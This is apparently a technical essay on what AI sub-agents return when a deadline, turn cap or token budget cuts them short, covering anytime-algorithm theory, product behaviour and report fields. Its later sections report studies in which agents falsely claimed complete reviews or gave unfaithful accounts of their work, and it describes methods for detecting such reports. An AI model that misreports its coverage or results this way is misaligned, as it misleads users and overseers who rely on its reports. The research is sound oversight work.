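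The evidence for an extension should be something software can check, such as the number of files reviewed or tests passed. Recent activity is too weak, since an agent that repeats the same search is also active. The sub-agent's own opinion isn't much better, because the models in *BAGEN* were late to identify failing runs.

Even good evidence of progress can mislead when the amount of work isn't fixed. In an attack like Forcepoint's, the agent would keep finding new topics, and each one would look like progress. Extensions therefore need a fixed maximum, however much progress the agent shows. They suit a fixed amount of work, such as a list of 40 files, much better than an open-ended search.

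Deadlines also do less damage when a sub-agent can resume afterwards, as Claude Code's sub-agents can after reaching a turn cap. A deadline that was too short would then delay the work but not destroy it.

If the work has to start again, the next agent should know why the previous attempt ended. After a missed deadline, Bernstein marks the task as failed and adds a note telling the next agent that the deadline, not a code error, ended the last attempt. The next agent can then try a smaller or faster approach instead of looking for a bug that may not exist.

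## Partial reports: what a sub-agent returns when it is cut short

A sub-agent that reaches its deadline or turn cap has often done much of its work, but if it returns nothing, the parent gets none of the findings. A user of OpenAI's Agents SDK describes such a case in the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*. The agent reached its maximum number of turns while calling tools, and the user could retrieve neither a final answer nor the last tool result. When the user caught the error and allowed another round of tool calls, the same error occurred.

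When a sub-agent is cut short, the parent may start the work again. *QwenGyre* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, includes a run in which an interruption ended a sub-agent's attempt at one component and the main agent later launched another. The record of the run contains 53 nodes for the interrupted attempt and 202 for the second, but these counts don't measure how much work the second attempt repeated.

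Starting again may not help. If a sub-agent gets through 12 of 20 files before reaching its turn cap, a replacement with the same task and cap will probably get through about the same 12.

The parent may also do nothing because it mistakes a lack of results for a negative finding. If it asked for a list of security problems and received an empty list, it may conclude that the code is safe.

### Contract and interruptible algorithms

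Artificial intelligence researchers worked on a similar problem in the late 1980s and 1990s when they studied anytime algorithms, whose results improve with more running time. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguishes two kinds. An interruptible algorithm has an answer whenever it is stopped, while a contract algorithm needs its running time set in advance and may have nothing useful if it is stopped earlier.

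Suppose a program plans a delivery route. An interruptible version could begin with any valid route and keep improving it. A contract version could divide the map into regions, plan each one in as much detail as the time allows, and join the pieces only at the end. Contract algorithms are often easier to design, but a user who needs the route early may get only unconnected pieces.

A sub-agent that reads 20 files and writes its only report at the end works like a contract algorithm. If it saves each finding to a list as it goes, it is closer to an interruptible algorithm.

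A contract algorithm can be made interruptible by running it repeatedly with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the latest completed result. The worst moment to stop is just before a run ends, because that run has used its time but has no result yet. Suppose that the stop comes just before the end of the run of length 2^(*k*+1). The time that has passed is less than

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*k*+1) = 2^(*k*+2) − 1 < 4 · 2^*k*,

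and the run of length 2^*k* is complete. A contract algorithm that had known its limit from the start could have produced the same result in time 2^*k*, so the interruptible version needs less than four times as long.

The runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes finish after a total of 15 minutes, and the 16-minute run would finish after 31. A stop just before then leaves the result of the 8-minute run, but the total time spent is almost 3.9 times the 8 minutes needed to produce it. Once the 16-minute run finishes, this ratio falls below two.

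Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, showed that no other sequence of limits guarantees a factor below four on a single processor. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, extended this to *m* processors working in parallel. The best possible factor is

(*m* + 1)^((*m*+1)/*m*) / *m*,

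which is 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two and about 1.7 for five. But five processors that each work 1.7 times as long use about 8.6 times as much computing as one run. For sub-agents, parallel attempts would therefore help with a deadline and make a token budget harder to keep.

### Where the theory stops fitting agents

Repeating a run is harmless only if the earlier runs changed nothing. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) combines several anytime algorithms into one system and assumes that their functions have no side effects, meaning that they compute a result and change nothing else. Agents often break this assumption. If runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes each begin by emailing a supplier, the supplier gets four emails. A run that edits code changes the code the next run starts from. Repeated runs suit research and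 other reading tasks much better, though every repeated read still uses tokens.

Bernstein and colleagues also assume that more time never makes a result worse. But an agent given more time may replace a correct finding with a wrong one, or lose early details when software summarises its context. Software that saves an agent's progress should therefore keep earlier versions.

In another respect the theory is too pessimistic, because a second run doesn't have to start from nothing. Bernstein and colleagues leave open what happens when each run can use information saved by the one before. If a sub-agent working through a list of files saves its finding after each one, it loses at most its work on the current file when it is cut short, and no run has to be repeated.

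Zilberstein measures the quality of an early answer by its certainty, its accuracy or its level of detail. None of these quite fits a file review that stops after 12 of 20 files. The review may be certain, accurate and detailed about the 12, but it contains no information about the other eight. A partial report therefore has to specify what it covers.

### Reasoning models that have to answer early

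*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models answer when their reasoning is cut short. The models first solved mathematics and programming problems in full. The researchers then replayed the reasoning and interrupted it at points between 10% and 90% of its original length. The main results cover the open-weight models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2.

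In one test, the models had to stop reasoning and answer immediately. Their answers were generally more accurate when the interruption came later, so the models worked almost like interruptible algorithms. On difficult problems, however, they often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they put this reasoning in code comments. When the researchers made the models begin the answer in a fixed format, the mathematics answers got shorter but less accurate.

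In another test, the models received only a request to answer faster. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on difficult ones, where Qwen and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and answered wrongly. Wu and colleagues call this panic. A request that came near the end could make the output longer, because the models spent tokens considering it.

These results suggest leaving room for a longer report than usual. They may also be a reason to ask a sub-agent for what it has found so far instead of telling it to hurry, since it would still have to give a complete answer if told to hurry. But Wu and colleagues did not test asking for partial findings. Their problems also involved no tools, whereas an agent that has read 12 files can report facts from them before it has finished reasoning.

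### What current systems return at a limit

The table covers two products, the OpenAI Agents SDK (documented in OpenAI's *Running agents*) and Hermes. It also covers two research systems in which one agent coordinates others, described in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) and *ArcticSwarm* (2026).

| System | Event | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turn cap, default setting | An error instead of a final answer |
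| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turn cap, with an error handler | An answer supplied by the developer's code |
| Hermes | Turn cap | A result marked `truncated: true`, with `max_iterations` as the reason |
| Hermes | Someone stops the sub-agent | The status `interrupted` and the sub-agent's last text |
| Hermes | No progress in a background sub-agent | Partial results if it stops within 120 seconds, otherwise the status `stalled` |
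| Hermes | The program restarts during the work | The status `unknown` |
| HTN-Orchestrate | A limit on a subtask | The supported findings and the remaining gaps |
| ArcticSwarm | The deadline for a forced report passes | A digest of the agents' shared board, made without a model |

The error handler partly meets the request of developers in Khan's catalogue for a way to end a run gracefully. In OpenAI's example, it returns "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." This message is accurate, but it contains none of the work, and it is returned as the run's final output, where a program would normally find a finished answer. The handler receives data about the run, so a developer can write one that returns the completed tool results instead.

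Hermes makes it much easier to tell what happened, though a clear status doesn't make the sub-agent's last text any more useful. The status `unknown` is especially useful because a restart leaves no proof of whether the sub-agent's last actions took effect. When someone stops a sub-agent that has workers of its own, Hermes stops the workers first and includes their partial results.

In HTN-Orchestrate, the coordinating agent uses the remaining time to collect whatever reports are ready. Its result includes the gaps as well as the findings, so it comes closest to a proper partial report.

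ArcticSwarm has a fallback in case the coordinating agent doesn't report. At a set threshold, the software refuses new tasks, stops the agent from waiting for old ones and adds an instruction to report to every tool result. If the agent still misses the deadline, the software builds a digest from the board where the agents post their findings. None of the reported runs reached that threshold, so the published results don't show how well agents respond to the instruction.

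### The fields of a partial report

Hermes tells each sub-agent to summarise what it did, what it found, which files it changed and what problems it met. That is a good start for work that ends normally. For interrupted work, *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) recommends adding the known effects, the outcomes still uncertain, the work still owed, the permitted next actions and the resources used. A refund request that timed out would be listed as an uncertain outcome.

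*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) also calls for references to evidence that the next agent can look up. Without them, that agent has to trust each finding or repeat the work behind it.

In an invented example, a parent asks a sub-agent to check 20 files of an online shop's code for database queries that an attacker could manipulate. Each file takes two turns. The cap is 26 turns, and the software reserves the last one for the report. The sub-agent checks 12 files in 24 turns and opens a 13th in the 25th turn.

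| Field | In the example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Partial | Software |
| Reason for stopping | Turn cap | Software |
| Findings, with sources | Unsafe queries in `orders.py`, line 88, and `search.py`, line 41; nothing found in ten other files, listed by name | Sub-agent |
| Not checked | Eight files, listed by name, including `payments.py`, which the sub-agent opened but did not finish | Software, from the assigned list and the saved findings |
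| Changes made | One new test for `orders.py` | Software, by comparing the files before and after |
| Resources used | 26 turns, 310,000 tokens, nine minutes | Software |
| How to resume | Session number; start with `payments.py` | Both |

Now suppose that the parent receives only the two unsafe queries. It had asked about 20 files, so it concludes that the other 18 are safe and tells the user that the shop needs two repairs. In fact, ten files passed the check and nobody has checked the other eight. If those eight are as likely to have a problem as the first 12, each has a one in six chance, and the chance that at least one of them has a problem is

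1 − (5/6)⁸ ≈ 0.77.

Twelve files are too few for a reliable estimate of the rate, but the parent's conclusion is probably wrong. The parent could make this mistake even more easily if the sub-agent had found nothing in the first 12 files, because it would then receive an empty list, the same result as a complete review of safe code.

With the full report, a second sub-agent needs 16 turns for the remaining files and one for its own report, so it can finish under the same cap. The report also includes the new test, so the second sub-agent won't write it again.

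An agent can also pass unfinished work to a new sub-agent instead of returning it. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), software warns an agent when its context is nearly full and tells it to delegate all the remaining work to a new sub-agent. A template requires the agent to include the full history, any state it has tracked, a summary of its progress and the next steps. The agent must also set a timeout of 86,400 seconds (24 hours) so that the new sub-agent does not end too early. If agents did this repeatedly, each new one would get another 24 hours, so the whole job would need its own deadline.

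### Unfinished work presented as finished

A report form is only useful if the sub-agent fills it in truthfully. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models review tasks much like the one above, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files fit into each model's context, and no limit forced the agents to stop early. The prompts asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

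The researchers used the record of tool calls to determine which files each agent had read. A file counted as read if the record contained even one line found only in that file, and files read by sub-agents counted too. Another model then compared the agent's reply and any saved report with this record.

The agent missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The table shows how some of the models, each with 100 runs, reported this.

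| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. Opus 5 had the lowest rate, at 59%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file.

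The models also failed in different ways. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap in its coverage. Requiring a list of unchecked files might help with such a model, because it would have to either report the gap or make a false statement that software can detect. Opus 5 always described its coverage, but the description was false in more than half of its incomplete reviews. An extra field would make little difference with such a model unless something checked it.

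In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited sub-agents. Requiring them increased coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Delegation also adds another point at which a gap in coverage can go unreported. Anthropic has acknowledged, as Smyth and colleagues note, that Opus 5 sometimes passes sub-agents' claims on to users without verifying them.

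False reports are also common outside tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. It found at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work in 162 of the reports (37%).

In one conversation, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said this would ensure they existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent found that its code skipped every database command because each one began with a comment. A list of edited files would not have exposed the problem, because it would have included the change without showing that it had no effect.

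Yang and colleagues examined 339 false claims from conversations in which a user objected and the agent admitted the error. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. The sample leaves out false claims that nobody noticed, so the true share of other kinds of error may be higher. Dealing with a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time.

Neither study covers agents cut short by a limit. A turn cap might make it easier for an agent to admit it did not finish, since the reason is obvious. But the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested also had an easy way to be honest, and most of those that missed files did not use it.

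### What software can enforce

Software can easily check whether a report has the right form. In Hermes, a parent can give each task a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields it expects. If the sub-agent's answer does not fit the schema, Hermes returns the errors and allows one correction. If the second attempt also fails, Hermes keeps the original text and marks it as not validated, so a missing bracket does not waste an hour of work. Nous Research recommends requiring only fields that the parent will read.

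A partial report can have the correct form and still be false. For example, a sub-agent that skipped eight files can return an empty list of unchecked files, and the report will pass the format check.

To make sure that there is a report at all, the software has to hold the report reserve. The models that Lin and colleagues tested often recognised a failing run only near the end of the budget, so a sub-agent should not have to decide for itself when to stop. The ordinary reservation rule, which only checks whether the next call fits into the budget, is not enough either. Before each call, the software should check that

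used + maximum next call + maximum report call afterwards ≤ budget.

Suppose a sub-agent has a budget of 500,000 tokens, counting resent text, and has used 400,000. Its conversation is 60,000 tokens long. The next call would send those 60,000, could generate 4,000 and could bring back a tool result of 8,000. The ordinary rule allows this call, because 464,000 is below the limit. But the report call after it would send 72,000 tokens and generate perhaps 3,000, and only 36,000 would remain. The stricter rule counts both calls, which would bring the total to 539,000, so the software asks for the report now and the run ends at 463,000. The report uses much more than the 3,000 tokens it contains, because the model has to read the conversation again to write it.

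Even with a reserve, the model provider may fail or the sub-agent may ignore the request. Saved progress protects against both. If the sub-agent in the file review writes each finding to a file immediately, the software can build a basic report without any model by listing the saved findings and subtracting the finished files from the 20 assigned. Hermes also keeps its live transcripts after the work ends and later deletes those older than seven days, but a transcript is much harder for a replacement to use than a list of findings.

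Saved progress is less reliable for actions outside the program, because a crash can happen before the sub-agent records an action it has taken. Like Zhu and Wang, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends checking with the service to see what happened in such cases before trying again.

The software should also record the stop and its consequences without relying on the sub-agent's account. Hermes already does some of this. If a sub-agent reports that a test server is running, but Hermes shut the server down when the sub-agent finished, the result lists the server as terminated. If a correction from the parent arrived too late, Hermes adds a note that it had no effect. When a sub-agent works on its own copy of the code, the result shows whether the copy contains saved or unsaved changes. If Hermes can't inspect the copy, it keeps the copy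 and warns the parent not to assume that the sub-agent produced nothing.

The findings are the hardest part to check. Comparing a report with the tool record can show that the sub-agent never opened a file, but not whether it understood a file it did open. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the record of the work, guided by the types of false claim they had found. On 419 reports, the method scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, which is still a useful result for a single question.

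Such a check has to go through the whole record of the work, so it should run outside the parent's context and return only the doubtful claims. The resources it uses also have to count against someone's budget. The check tests only whether a report matches the record. If a web page contains a wrong figure and the sub-agent copies it correctly, the report will pass.
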